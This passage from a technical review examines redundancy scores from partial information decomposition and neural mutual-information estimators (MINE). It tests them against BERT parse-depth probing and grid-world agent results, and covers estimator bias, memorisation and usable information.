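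R totals zero in either order because the first order starts with −0.69 for the synergy. A redundancy measure that can't be negative can't make this correction. Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's basic axioms and also obey a chain rule for the target. Testing a coarser property, as suggested, therefore works for R, but with a measure that satisfies those axioms, the redundancies for successive parts of a property needn't add up to the redundancy for the whole.

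Zero seems the better answer for finding spare copies, because a model that lost the shallow-or-deep bit could not recover it from the odd-or-even bit, and altering one bit would not leave a duplicate in the other. But a measure that works sensibly here can give strange answers in other cases. The table below shows four measures, with redundancy before the slash and synergy after it. Hi-Fi, which began as a method for ranking input variables, sets redundancy to R if R is positive and to zero otherwise, the lowest value that the limits allow. Minimum mutual information sets it to the amount in the weaker half, the highest value they allow.

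| Measure, in nats | Separate bits | Copy plus cipher | Two noisy copies | Airline sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.222 / 0 | 0.089 / 0 |
| Bertschinger and others | 0 / 0 | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.368 / 0.146 | 0.089 / 0 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.368 / 0.146 | 0.642 / 0.553 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.368 / 0.146 | 0.683 / 0.594 |

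(The noisy copies are two of those from the earlier repetition code. The last column is the odd-or-even design, with the depths as common as they are in the airline sentence.)

In every cell, redundancy minus synergy equals R, so the measures differ only in how much they add to both terms. Depending on the measure, the shared information in the airline sentence is either a small fraction of what each part carries or nearly all of it.

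R also depends on whether the noisy copies make the same errors. It is 0.222 nats if their errors are independent, but rises to 0.368 if the errors are always the same, because reading the second copy then adds nothing. Bertschinger's measure gives 0.368 in both cases. R is lower with independent errors even though a decoder can learn more about the bit from that pair. A modest R can therefore mean that the halves share little information, or that they hold the same information with different noise.

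### Splits into more than two parts

An experimenter might cut an embedding into three or more parts to look for further copies, but the sign of the score then becomes harder to interpret. McGill's interaction information extends to more variables, and Williams and Beer calculate it for three exact copies of a bit and for three random bits whose combined XOR is the target. The value is +0.69 nats in both cases, although the first system is purely redundant and the second purely synergistic.

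Adding the information in the parts and subtracting the information in the whole avoids this failure but has another. Griffith and Koch start with two fair bits and a target that is 1 only if both bits are 1. The sum minus the whole is −0.131 nats, which indicates synergy. They then add a third part, an exact copy of the first bit. The two original bits still combine as before, but the score rises to +0.085 nats. Information that three parts share is counted three times in the sum and only once in the whole, so it can outweigh the synergy.

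Full decompositions also have problems. The number of terms grows from 4 for two parts to 7,579 for five. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property while keeping every term non-negative. In the counterexample, the three parts are two independent fair bits and their XOR, and the target is all three together.

Any two of these parts are independent, so under the identity property they share no information. But any two determine the third, so each part's 0.69 nats of information must be redundant with the other two taken together. These three separate terms of 0.69 nats add up to 2.08 nats, but the whole system contains only two independent bits, or 1.39 nats, so some other term must be negative.

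### The lack of an agreed measure

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. They check 19 measures against a long list of proposed properties. Bertschinger's measure satisfies the most, 16, but is defined only for two sources. Liardi and colleagues also use an automatic theorem prover to find which properties are compatible. For two sources, a measure that keeps the original axioms has to give up only the chain rule for the target. No existing measure comes that close to satisfying the full list, which may mean a better one is possible or some incompatibilities remain undiscovered.

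Some of the 19 measures allow negative amounts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation, because an observation can make the true value seem less likely. Under such a measure, a positive R does not guarantee at least R nats of shared information, because synergy can be negative. Van Santen and colleagues give an example with two identical copies of a noisy bit. R is 0.368 nats, but a measure by Lyu and others assigns the pair only 0.222 nats of redundancy and a negative synergy.

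Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to choose a measure that suits their question. Researchers who expect independent sources to share no information about their joint state should use a measure that gives zero redundancy in that case. Those who think of information as a quantity that can be sent or used should avoid measures that can give negative values. Researchers with noisy data also benefit from a measure that changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly.

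Researchers have begun to apply decomposition to language models, as in the 2026 paper *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, but it is hard to apply to embeddings. Many of the measures are defined only for discrete variables, others only for normal distributions, and few extend to continuous variables in general. An embedding consists of hundreds of continuous numbers, while parse depth takes a few whole-number values. Computing R requires only three mutual informations, which researchers can at least try to estimate with a trained network.

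## The measurements on BERT and on game-playing agents

Tucker and colleagues ran the test on three versions of BERT. In the same year, Tucker and Shah, with other co-authors, ran it on small networks trained to play simple games. Every result was positive. The two halves of BERT's embeddings seem to share more than 2 nats of information about parse depth, and the two halves of a game-playing agent's internal state seem to share roughly 0.6 nats about nearby obstacles.

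All the figures come from MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. Tucker and colleagues call its estimates "conservative but tight", meaning that they don't exceed the true value or fall far below it. The BERT result depends on the estimates being conservative and the agent result on their being tight.

### Three versions of BERT

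The first model, Mask, is BERT-base as released. QA is the same model after further training on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. NLI is BERT-base after further training to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

For each model, Tucker and colleagues took the layer-4 embeddings for the first 5,000 examples in the Penn Treebank. If each example is a sentence, that is about 120,000 words, because sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the corpus average about 24 words. Z1 was dimensions 1 to 384, Z2 was dimensions 385 to 768, and D was the depth of each word in its parse tree. They estimated each quantity five times and reported the mean. The standard deviation was always below 0.2 nats.

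| Model | I(Z1;D) | I(Z2;D) | I(Z;D) | R | Z2 adds to Z1 | Z1 adds to Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| QA | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| NLI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

(All values are in nats. The last three columns follow from the first three. Rounding could shift R by up to 0.15 and the last two columns by up to 0.1.)

R cannot exceed the information in the less informative half, and in all three models it is within 0.1 of that limit. Taken at face value, this means that the second half contains almost all of the fourth layer's information about depth, and the first half duplicates most of it.

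Tucker and colleagues conclude that the full embedding adds "little to no information" to either half. The measurements support this for the second half in every model, but for the first half only in QA. In Mask and NLI, the second half adds 0.5 nats to the first, nearly a fifth of the total. With five trials and a standard deviation below 0.2, each mean has a standard error below 0.09, so the difference between two means has a standard error below 0.13. A gap of 0.5 nats is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the gaps of 0.1 could well be.

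By the same arithmetic, R has a standard error below 0.16, so variation between trials cannot explain a score of 2.1. However, all five trials used the same sentences and BERT weights, so they can only have differed in the estimator's random elements, such as its starting weights and the order of the data. Their agreement shows that the estimator is repeatable, but the standard deviation would not reflect an error common to all five.

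### Agents in a grid world

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, trained pairs of agents to play a game called Parent-Child on a five-by-five grid. The child cannot move, and it sees its own location only once, at the start. The parent can move, and at every step it sees its location and the cells around it. Each cell has a 10% chance of containing an obstacle, and a parent that hits one is stuck for the rest of the game. Both agents receive a reward if the parent is at the child's location after 20 steps, so the child has to communicate its location and the parent has to avoid the obstacles. The experimenters trained five pairs until they succeeded every time.

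Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Z was the parent's hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers, which the experimenters cut into halves of 64. In place of parse depth, the property was S, a list of eight yes-or-no values recording which of the eight surrounding cells held an obstacle. MINE gave about 0.7 nats for each half and 0.8 for the whole, with standard deviations below 0.1 across the five pairs:

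R = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats

Each half therefore adds only about 0.1 nats to the other. The experimenters regard this as proof that the state encodes the obstacles redundantly.

They repeated the calculation for the parent's cell state, a second vector that this type of network carries along. They also repeated it for the child's two state vectors, using the child's location as the property, and for simulated cars at a road junction, using the presence of another car as the property. They found positive redundancy in every case but give no figures. In both studies they limit the claim to the first and second halves, and note that other divisions might describe the redundancy better.

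### How MINE works

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) turns the measurement into a comparison between real and shuffled pairs. A real pair contains a word's embedding and that word's depth, while a shuffled pair replaces the depth with that of another word picked at random. If embeddings carried no information about depth, the two kinds of pair would have the same distribution. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

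MINE trains a network T that takes an embedding and a depth and returns a single number, the score of the pair. For any T at all, the following inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, holds:

I(Z;D) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

The right-hand side is larger when the network T gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. At each training step, the experimenter draws a batch of real pairs, makes shuffled pairs by drawing the same number of depths from the whole pool, computes the right-hand side, and adjusts the weights of T to increase it. The final value is the estimate.

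The best possible score is the logarithm of how much more likely the depth becomes once the embedding is known, ln[p(d|z)/p(d)]. Take the part of the toy embedding that shows only whether a word of the airline sentence is shallow or deep. Learning that a word is shallow raises the probability of depth 1 from 2/7 to 2/3, a factor of 7/3, and it does the same for depth 0. Learning that a word is deep multiplies the probabilities of depths 2 and 3 by 7/4. The ideal network therefore gives a score of ln(7/3) to real pairs with a shallow word and ln(7/4) to real pairs with a deep word, and an extremely low score to pairs that cannot occur. The average over the three shallow and four deep words is

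(3 × 0.847 + 4 × 0.560) / 7 = 0.683 nats

The average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs is 1, so the second term is zero and the bound equals the true mutual information. A cruder network that scores every possible pair 1 and every impossible pair 0 gives a bound of only 0.371 nats. Doubling the score for possible pairs to 2 raises the bound to 0.551 nats, and training consists of many such improvements.

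Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE's estimate converges to the true mutual information given enough data and a suitable network. In their tests on pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, MINE was much more accurate than an older method based on the distances between neighbouring points.

The network that Tucker and colleagues used for BERT first compresses the embedding into 64 weighted sums and expands the depth into another 64 numbers. It joins the two lists, passes them through two layers of 1,024 units, and outputs the score. It has about 1.2 million weights. They trained it in batches of 32 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By the end of training, they write, the estimates "appeared to have converged".

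The first step may favour a positive result, because the network reduces each half to 64 numbers and the whole embedding to 64 as well. If the halves held different information about depth that needed more than 64 directions in total, the network would lose some of it from the whole embedding but not from either half. The estimate of I(Z;D) would then be too low and R too high. The loss is probably small, because Hewitt and Manning's linear probes did no better with more than 64 or 128 directions.

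### The formula in the appendix

The formula that Tucker and colleagues print in their appendix differs from the one above. It lacks the logarithm:

(average of T over real pairs) − (average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

This is also a valid lower bound, because ln x is always less than x, but it can never reach the true value. Its best score is again ln[p(d|z)/p(d)], for which the average of eᵀ is 1. The formula subtracts this average rather than its logarithm, which is 0, so the bound's maximum is I(Z;D) − 1. That maximum is −0.317 nats for the toy embedding and −1 for two unrelated variables.

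Belghazi and colleagues have a second version of MINE with no logarithm, but its last term is the average of eᵀ⁻¹. The −1 in the exponent lets this bound reach the true value, with scores one unit higher than they would be without it. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) shows that the bound is still never above the Donsker–Varadhan bound for the same network, because ln x never exceeds x/e.

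It is unclear from the paper whether the logarithm is missing only from the printed formula or also from the program. If the program omitted it too, an ideal network would understate each of the three quantities by one nat. R adds two of these quantities and subtracts the third, so it would also be one nat too low, and the positive result would still hold. But the true information in the whole embedding would then be about 3.7 or 3.8 nats, which is as much as 45 equally likely depths could provide. A misprint seems more likely, because even the published figures are hard to reconcile with the uncertainty in parse depth.

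### Checking the figures against the entropy

If MINE works as intended, each of the three estimates is a lower bound. R is not, because it adds two lower bounds and subtracts a third:

true R = reported R + (shortfall for Z1) + (shortfall for Z2) − (shortfall for Z)

A large underestimate for the whole embedding can therefore produce a false positive, as Gat and Tishby warned for brain cells. The lower limit on R given earlier, I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) − H(D), avoids this problem because it does not use the estimate for the whole embedding.

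For BERT, the mutual-information estimates for the two halves add up to 4.8 nats in Mask, 5.0 in NLI and 5.5 in QA. An entropy of 4.8 nats would require depth to be as spread out as 121 equally likely levels, which is impossible in sentences that average 24 words. R is therefore positive however much information the whole embedding holds, unless MINE greatly overestimated the halves. If H(D) were 2.4 nats, for example, the true values for the two halves in Mask would only need to add up to just over 2.4 nats, half the reported total, to guarantee a positive R.

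For the agents, the ceiling does not guarantee a positive score. A cell with a 10% chance of containing an obstacle has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so eight independent cells have 2.6. This assumes that cells beyond the edge of the grid count as empty. The two halves total only 1.4 nats, and subtracting the ceiling of 2.6 leaves −1.2. The positive score therefore depends on the estimate of 0.8 nats for the whole state. If the halves really carry 0.7 each and the whole carries 1.4, R is zero.

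Such an error is possible. The parent can step into only four of the eight surrounding cells, and those four account for 1.3 nats. A state that recorded all four would carry at least 1.3 nats. Since each half carries 0.7 nats, R could then be at most 0.1 nats. The parent may not need all four, because only obstacles on its route matter. Still, the estimate has to be tight, and the study reports no check of this, such as a run with a larger network.

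The ceiling also limits each estimate separately, and here the BERT figures are in trouble. A value of 2.8 nats is possible only if H(D) is at least 2.8, which means that depth must be as spread out as 16 equally likely levels. Tucker and colleagues don't report the entropy of their depth labels. But a whole-number quantity with standard deviation σ has an entropy of at most ½ ln[2πe(σ² + 1/12)], so the spread of the depths shows which estimates can be right:

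| Standard deviation of depth | Highest possible H(D), in nats | Estimates within this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.12 | None of the nine |
| 2.5 | 2.34 | 2.2 and 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.2 and 2.3 |
| 3.5 | 2.68 | 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.81 | All nine |

The average depth also limits the entropy. For a given average, entropy is highest when the probabilities of depths 0, 1, 2 and so on fall by a constant factor from each depth to the next. For this distribution to reach 2.8 nats, words must average about 5.6 steps from the root, and 15% of words must be roots. In sentences that average 24 words, only about 4% of words are roots, so the average depth would have to be higher than 5.6. This seems high for newspaper sentences, though confirming it would require counting the labels.

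Even an entropy of exactly 2.8 nats would raise doubts, because the layer-4 embeddings of QA and NLI would then determine the depth of every word. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe picked the wrong root in 12% of sentences when it read the seventh layer of BERT-base, although that probe is a much simpler network.

### Overfitting

If some of the BERT estimates are above the ceiling, MINE is not acting as a lower bound. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) proves that MINE bounds the true value from below in the limit of large samples, and infers that it is unlikely to overestimate. With a limited sample, the network can memorise individual pairs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

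An embedding of 768 finely graded numbers is practically unique, so within a fixed set of sentences it identifies its word and therefore the word's depth, even if the numbers are pure noise. A network that memorized every pair of embedding and depth would raise the Donsker–Varadhan bound, computed over the whole set, to H(D), the entropy of depth, whether it was given the first half of the embedding, the second half or all of it. Embeddings of pure noise could therefore get R = H(D) + H(D) − H(D) = H(D), the highest score the test can give.

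The QA figures of 2.7, 2.8 and 2.8 fit this pattern. The other two models fit it less well, because the estimates for their first halves are 0.4 nats lower than those for their second halves. Complete memorisation would have removed that gap, so at least these estimates probably reflect some real difference between the halves, or a difference in how easily the network can memorise them.

An experimenter can rule out memorisation by training the network on some sentences and computing the bound on others. Tucker and colleagues mention a validation set for their probes, but not for the mutual-information estimates. They trained the network, which had 1.2 million weights, for 50 passes over roughly 120,000 words.

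The plateau in the estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) found this in a similar setting in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They generated pairs of 500-number vectors that shared exactly 4 bits (2.77 nats) of information, almost the same as MINE's estimate for BERT. They then trained two estimators related to MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE, on 256 or 16,384 pairs. The estimates on the training data started below the true value and rose past it, with no visible change in the curve where they crossed it. On held-out pairs, the estimates rose and then collapsed. Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that experimenters cannot rely on a fixed number of epochs or a plateau in training to decide when to stop.

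Memorisation is less of a worry for the agents. Complete memorisation would have produced estimates near 2.6 nats, but the reported values are 0.7 and 0.8. Partial memorisation might raise the estimate for the whole state more than the estimate for half of it, since the whole state gives the network twice as many numbers to identify each example by. This would lower R and make a positive result harder to obtain.

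### Bias and variance within a batch

Even without memorisation, MINE can overestimate mutual information. Its second term is the logarithm of an average, which in practice the network computes over one batch. The logarithm curves downward, so batches with an unusually low average lower the result more than batches with an unusually high one raise it. As Wunder and colleagues explain, the second term is therefore too low on average. MINE subtracts this term, so the estimate is too high.

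Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show how the problem grows with the amount of information. For an ideal network and a batch of n shuffled pairs, the variance of the average of eᵀ is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information. With 2.8 nats and n = 32, this is about 0.48, a standard deviation of 0.69 around an average of 1. Averaging the bound over thousands of batches would remove the scatter but not the bias, which is roughly half the variance, or a quarter of a nat. Much of it cancels in R. For Mask, the biases for the two halves would be about 0.13 and 0.19 nats and that for the whole about 0.22, so R would be only 0.1 too high.

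These figures assume batches of 32 words. If Tucker and colleagues meant 32 sentences, each batch would have more than 700 words and the bias would almost disappear.

A badly trained network can cause larger errors. Suppose one shuffled pair in eight happens to have the right depth for its word. About one batch in 70 will then contain no such pair. If the network gives wrong pairs a score of −100, the second term in that batch is −100, and subtracting it adds 100 nats to the estimate for the batch. Lowering the scores of wrong pairs further can raise the average over batches without limit. This is one way an estimate could exceed even H(D). Belghazi and colleagues use a moving average over many batches to correct the direction in which training adjusts the weights. This reduces the tendency of training to lower the scores in this way, but it doesn't correct the bound if the experimenter still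 computes it one batch at a time.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, trace the difficulty to rare events. A few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of eᵀ, and a sample of N pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event whose probability is 1/N. They point out that Belghazi and colleagues overlooked this in a theorem on how many samples MINE needs. That number grows exponentially with the range of scores the network can give.

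McAllester and Stratos also prove that any method that guarantees a lower bound on mutual information with high confidence, without assumptions about the distribution, will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. For 120,000 words, this limit is about 28 nats, which is a problem for measuring hundreds of bits but not for measuring 2.8 nats.

### Consistency tests

Since the true mutual information in real data is usually unknown, Song and Ermon propose three checks on an estimator. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, it should not increase when the data are processed further, and it should double for two independent copies of a system. They ran these checks on MINE and three other estimators, using handwritten digits and small photographs, and no estimator passed all three.

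MINE passed the first check. In the second, the experimenters gave each estimator an image and its top rows, then added a duplicate of the image and a smaller portion of the same rows, which should not have changed the estimate. MINE did poorly on this check with the handwritten digits, possibly because of numerical instability.

The third check is closest to the redundancy test. The experimenters estimated the mutual information between two unrelated images and the top rows of both, which should have been double the estimate for one image. For MINE and the other estimators that compare real with shuffled pairs, the ratio of the two estimates was close to 2 only when very few rows were visible. With many rows it fell towards 1, so the estimate for two images was hardly higher than for one.

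An estimator with this fault will indicate redundancy where there is none. If the two halves of the parent's state recorded different cells and carried 0.7 nats each, the estimator might return 0.8 for the whole instead of 1.4, which would produce the reported score. The fault is less likely at this scale, because the estimators did double their values when the images shared little information. But Tucker and colleagues could have tested for it directly by running MINE on two artificial halves that describe different cells.

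This fault would not change the sign of the BERT result, which doesn't depend on the estimate for the whole embedding. The most useful check for BERT would be to make the depths independent of the embeddings by shuffling them among the words once, before training, and then to train the network on the shuffled depths. The true mutual information would then be zero, so any mutual information estimated on the training data would be the result of memorisation. Neither study reports such a run.

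*CCMI* (2019), which proposes a different estimator, describes MINE's results as very sensitive to the number of layers and units in its network, the batch size and the learning rate. Tucker and colleagues give one set of values for BERT and do not say how the estimates change with other values.

### More reliable estimates

Researchers have since developed ways to detect some of these errors. Abdelaleem and colleagues track the estimate on held-out data during training, stop at the epoch where it peaks, and report the training estimate from that epoch. They also repeat the measurement on smaller and smaller random subsets of the data. If the estimate changes linearly as the subsets shrink, they extrapolate to an unlimited sample; otherwise they report that the measurement has failed. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) adopts the same stopping rule.

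One of their tests resembles the BERT measurement. Each example was a pair of 784-pixel images showing different handwritten versions of the same digit. The images had only the digit in common, so their true mutual information could not exceed 2.30 nats, the entropy of ten equally likely digits. From 16,384 examples, the procedure estimated 2.17 nats, with an uncertainty of 0.08. An estimate can therefore stay below a known maximum with inputs about as long as BERT's embeddings and far fewer examples than Tucker and colleagues had.

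In these experiments, the estimates were accurate only when the variables were related in a simple way. A few hundred examples were enough when 10 underlying variables carried the shared 2.77 nats, but when the same amount was spread over 100 or 500, the estimates remained well below the true value even with about 100,000 examples. It should help that depth is a single number. BERT's prior processing of the text should also help, because in tests on photographs, estimates settled much faster when the network received the output of a pretrained image model than when it had to learn from the pixels.

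In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information, so that it predicts the value for a new dataset directly and gives a range of uncertainty. On average, it needed about half as many samples as the next best method. But they trained it on datasets of 10 to 500 samples, with variables of 2 to 32 dimensions, so it isn't ready for embeddings of 768 dimensions. They list high dimensionality, small samples and large amounts of information as conditions in which existing estimators still perform poorly.

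For parse depth, a simpler method may be enough. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated by a trained model's cross-entropy. In general the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both terms may be too high. But depth takes only a few values, so an experimenter can estimate H(D) very accurately by counting, then subtract a probe's cross-entropy on held-out sentences, as Pimentel and colleagues do. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed H(D), and a probe that has only memorised its training data will do badly on new sentences. If the estimates for the two halves added up to clearly more than H(D), the embedding would have to be redundant, however much information about depth the whole embedding contained.

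## Information present in principle and information a decoder can use

Suppose an experimenter had an estimator with none of MINE's errors, which always returned the exact mutual information. The redundancy score would then be almost useless, because nearly every embedding would get the highest possible score. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Different sentences, and different positions in the same sentence, give different embeddings. An embedding therefore determines the whole sentence and the word's place in it.
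2. The same is true of each half of the embedding.
3. The sentence and the word's position determine the word's parse depth.

If all three hold, either half leaves no uncertainty about depth, and so

I(Z1;D) = I(Z2;D) = I(Z;D) = H(D)

R = H(D) + H(D) − H(D) = H(D)

The airline sentence shows how little this requires. Let Z1 be a word's position in the sentence, from 1 to 7, and let Z2 be its rank when the seven words are in alphabetical order. Either number is enough to identify the word, and therefore its depth. R is 1.277 nats, the maximum, although neither numbering has anything to do with grammar.

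The argument applies equally well to properties other than parse depth, such as whether the sentence has an even number of vowels, and it does not require a trained model. A network with random weights still turns the same sentence into the same vectors every time, so a large enough lookup table could convert those vectors into depths. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which a representation that assigns each sentence an arbitrary whole number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does.

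### Whether an embedding determines its sentence

Pimentel and colleagues assume that every embedding BERT produces is unique. They argue that two embeddings are infinitely unlikely to coincide because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This is plausible but not a proof, since a network could give every sentence the same vector even though uncountably many are possible. They use the assumption to prove that BERT's embeddings of a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

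In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that causal decoder-only models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, give any two different prompts different vectors at their last token. This holds with probability one over the random starting weights, both before training and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

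The proof takes two prompts, s and t, and considers the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(t;θ)‖²

The parts of the network are all real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and so is h. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a plane. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the attention and feed-forward layers and give the two tokens different input vectors. If they first differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position copies information from the place where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient step cannot map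 a region of positive volume into the set of collisions, so training doesn't create them either.

A search of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, also found no collisions in any layer of the real models tested, meaning that no two prompts had the same vector. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. A second search took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

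Even for these models, the theorem doesn't fully establish the first premise. In "The horse raced", the verb "raced" is the root and has depth 0. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the root is "fell", and "raced" modifies "horse", which puts it at depth 2. A causal model gives "raced" the same vector in both sentences because the vector depends only on "raced" and the words before it. The vector determines only those words, so I(Z;D) is less than H(D). If both halves determine those words, however, the three mutual informations are still equal, and R still equals all the information the embedding contains about depth.

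BERT reads the words on both sides, so it avoids this problem, but the theorem does not cover it. The proof probably extends to BERT, because attention is real-analytic with or without the restriction to earlier tokens, and an attention head can be set to copy from a later position as easily as from an earlier one. The details would still need adapting, since BERT places its normalization steps differently and its developers trained it with Adam, a more elaborate method than plain gradient descent. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has a related result for randomly initialized transformers. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, that result only guarantees different vectors at a position where the two prompts have different tokens, so it does not guarantee that the vector for "raced" changes when a word elsewhere in the sentence does.

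### Whether half an embedding is enough

An embedding can determine the sentence even if one of its halves does not. For example, if the first half contained a serial number for the sentence and position and the second half contained only zeros, every embedding would be unique, but the second half would carry no information.

Nikolaou and colleagues don't state a result for halves of the vector, but their method seems to give one. Let h₁(θ) be the squared distance computed from only the first half of the dimensions. This function is still real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one setting of the weights that makes it nonzero. For prompts that differ before the last token, they construct a setting in which the difference appears in dimension 1, which is in the first half. Sending the difference to dimension 385 instead would make the distance nonzero in the second half. For prompts with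 different last tokens, one can choose input vectors that differ in the required dimension. The part of the proof about training concerns only the weights, so it needs no change.

The same reasoning applies to any single dimension as well as to halves, so in exact arithmetic one number out of 768 would almost surely determine the whole prompt. The exact test would then show 768 complete copies of the information about depth rather than two, and every possible split would pass.

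### Precision, noise and ambiguous sentences

Computers round numbers, which Pimentel and colleagues mention in a footnote but set aside. Rounding invalidates the claim about single dimensions, because a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible sentences. Even the 120,000 or so words in Tucker and colleagues' sample form 7.2 billion pairs, so we would expect one or two pairs to share a value if the values were spread as evenly as possible.

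Half an embedding consists of 384 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 32 bits each, far more than the about 450 bits needed to specify a sentence of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Rounding therefore gives no general reason to expect different sentences to produce the same half. However, Nikolaou and colleagues measured distances only between whole vectors, and the distance between two halves can be smaller.

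Noise matters more, because the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues is certain to succeed only if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the closest alternatives. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the closest pair they found was 0.001 apart, an error of 0.0005 could be too large. If an experimenter added noise to the embeddings, tiny differences between them would no longer count, and R could vary from one model to another. But the result would depend on how much noise the experimenter chose, since BERT itself adds none after training.

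The third premise, that sentence and position determine depth, fails for ambiguous sentences. If "telescope" is treated as the head of "with" in "She saw the man with the telescope", it has depth 1 if she used it to see him and depth 2 if he was holding it. If 5% of words had two equally likely depths, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 nats. Inconsistent annotation would add a little more. All three mutual informations would fall by the same amount, and so would R.

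None of these objections restores the exact test. With S for the sentence and i for the word's position, the result becomes

R = I(S,i;D)

whenever each half determines the sentence and position. This is a fact about the language and the annotation scheme. The model doesn't come into it.

### What the estimates measure instead

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as estimating mutual information. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Others had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the embedding encodes, but Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two. They also conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the embeddings. They suggest studying how easily information can be extracted, though they leave it to others to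 define "easily".

Their own experiments show why a definition was needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, as sources of information about part of speech in eleven languages. If BERT's embedding determines the word, it cannot carry less information than a fixed vector for that word. Yet the estimate for BERT was no higher than fastText's in six of the languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The probes found it harder to extract the information from BERT.

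The same interpretation applies to Tucker and colleagues' results. For the original BERT, they reported 2.2 nats about depth in the first half and 2.6 in the second. If each half determines the sentence and position, the true values are equal, and the 0.4-nat gap reflects how well one kind of network, trained on one sample, could extract the information from each half.

Experiments on recovering text show the gap between the information present in a vector and the information a decoder recovers. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, works through the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on the same model's last layer,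 with prompts of ten tokens. With 1,000 search steps per token and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and checking 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%, even though the vectors contained the same information.

Both methods had access to the model's weights and to the vectors at all positions, whereas a redundancy test uses one word's vector or half of it. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering a prompt from its final vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

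### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the decoder's limits into the definition of information. The analyst chooses a class of decoders, V. Each decoder f takes an embedding z and returns a probability f[z](d) for every possible depth d. It must also make a forecast f[∅](d) without an embedding. For any forecast that a decoder in V can make, V must also contain a decoder that makes the same forecast whatever the input, so that it is always possible to ignore the embedding.

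The uncertainty that remains about depth is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the class can achieve:

H_V(D|Z) = inf over f in V of the average of −ln f[Z](D)

H_V(D) is the same quantity without the embedding. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→D) = H_V(D) − H_V(D|Z)

V-information is never negative, and it is zero if the embedding and the depth are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed normal error, it equals the variance of depth multiplied by the share of it that the regression explains, up to the choice of units. If the decoders in V assign a probability to each depth and can match the overall frequencies of the depths, H_V(D) equals H(D).

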